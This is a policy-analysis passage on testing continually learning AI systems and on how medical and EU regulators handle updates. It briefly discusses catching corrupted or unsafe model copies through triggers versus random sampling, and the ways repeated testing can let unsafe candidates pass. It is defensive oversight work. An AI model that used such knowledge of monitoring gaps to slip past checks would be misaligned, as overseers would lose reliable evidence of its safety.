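Random sampling is also a poor way to catch attacks. If someone has corrupted one copy in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. Triggers can run on every copy, and the developer can test more of the copies that set them off, as long as the overall estimate corrects for the oversampling. For example, suppose 2% of copies set off a trigger, and 10% of those are unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall unsafe share is then 0.7%, but drawing half the sample from each group without correcting for it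 would give an estimate of 5.3%.

Testing a personal assistant also means copying its owner's notes and conversations into a sandbox, and some owners will refuse. If owners who ask for harmful things refuse more often, the sample will make the assistants look safer than they are.

### Releasing only tested snapshots

A developer can avoid much of the drift by keeping the learning system internal and giving users only frozen snapshots that have passed the tests. If a snapshot fails, users keep the old one. Cursor does roughly this, with releases only hours apart.

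However, users wait longer for improvements. With weekly copies and a day of testing, they wait 4.5 days on average for something the system has already learned. The internal system also learns from feedback on the released snapshot's replies, which differ more from the internal system's own replies as the snapshot gets older. A system that writes notes, like the furniture shop's agent, would still change between releases.

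Developers could also end up testing candidates until one passes. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing, a developer who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of passing at least one. Using new test questions for each candidate doesn't solve this, because the problem is the number of attempts. The developer should record every failure and require stronger evidence from later candidates.

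A developer who keeps reusing the same questions may also gradually tune the model to them, even if the model never trains on them. The right answers can also change over time. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system behaves consistently instead of comparing each reply with a fixed answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied the method to continual learning. It can also miss a system that is consistently wrong.

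### How medical regulators treat updates

Regulators of medical devices have already had to decide which updates need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to get permission for a set of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

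- The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will get the same change or each hospital or patient a different one.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
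- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The current edition of the guidance, from August 2025, keeps the three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law. The plan can include continuous learning, which the FDA defines as changes that software makes automatically. The agency suggests limiting what such updates may do, and it decides case by case whether to accept them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

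Several of the recommendations would suit forked snapshots of any learning system. The manufacturer should keep test data separate from training data, explain how it will prevent repeated tests from revealing too much about that data, and withhold an update that fails. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest existing version, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed over many updates.

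In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer has permission under an approved plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. In one scenario, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the software can now also predict instability. The plan doesn't cover this, so the update may need a separate review. A developer who repeated only the planned measurements would have missed the new ability.

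Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies seem to have counted devices differently.

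A device can have an update plan without learning while doctors use it. The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the manufacturer retrained the model separately, tested it on patients who were not in the training data, and required it to meet the original accuracy standards. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. This process is much closer to releasing tested snapshots than to continual learning.

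Authorised devices that learn in use appear to be very rare or nonexistent. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described AI devices on the US market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, reports that more than 1,500 devices had been authorised by June 2026 and that they were still generally locked. Regulators in Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

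China does not allow medical devices to learn in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the country's regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change if the performance difference from the last registered version is statistically significant. Whether a change counts as major therefore depends heavily on the number of cases tested. If a device's detection rate falls from 90% to 88%, a comparison using 200 cases for each version would probably find no significant difference, while one using 5,000 cases each probably would. A fixed tolerance, such as a maximum loss of 1 percentage point, would treat the same change the same way at any sample size, provided the manufacturer also had to test enough cases.

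Vokinger and colleagues argue for letting devices learn. As Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the proposal, regulators should monitor devices after approval and run standardised tests while the learning occurs. A standard test would let a regulator compare a device with its earlier versions and with copies that had learned in other hospitals. Running the test on frozen forks would keep the device from learning the answers. Such testing is realistic for a device that does one job, such as finding fractures on X-rays. It is much harder for a chatbot that learns separately for each user, because no standard test could cover everything the chatbot does.

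### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals explicitly with systems that continue to learn after release. Its main provisions apply to high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, so a general coding assistant would usually fall outside them. A provider has to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Three articles determine what happens when the system changes:

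- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.
- Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system that continues to learn produces biased outputs that influence its later inputs. Providers have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.
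- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

The exemption works much like an American change control plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might write that the system will "improve with use" and claim that this covers every update. A stricter description would name the behaviours that may change, their limits and the tests that will check them. Regular tests of forked snapshots could then provide evidence that the live system had stayed within those limits, although the Act doesn't require them.

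An update may also count as a significant change under the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation and need a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell models that don't change. The proposed reform would introduce change control plans for medical devices too, but only for changes the manufacturer can predict when applying.

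The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
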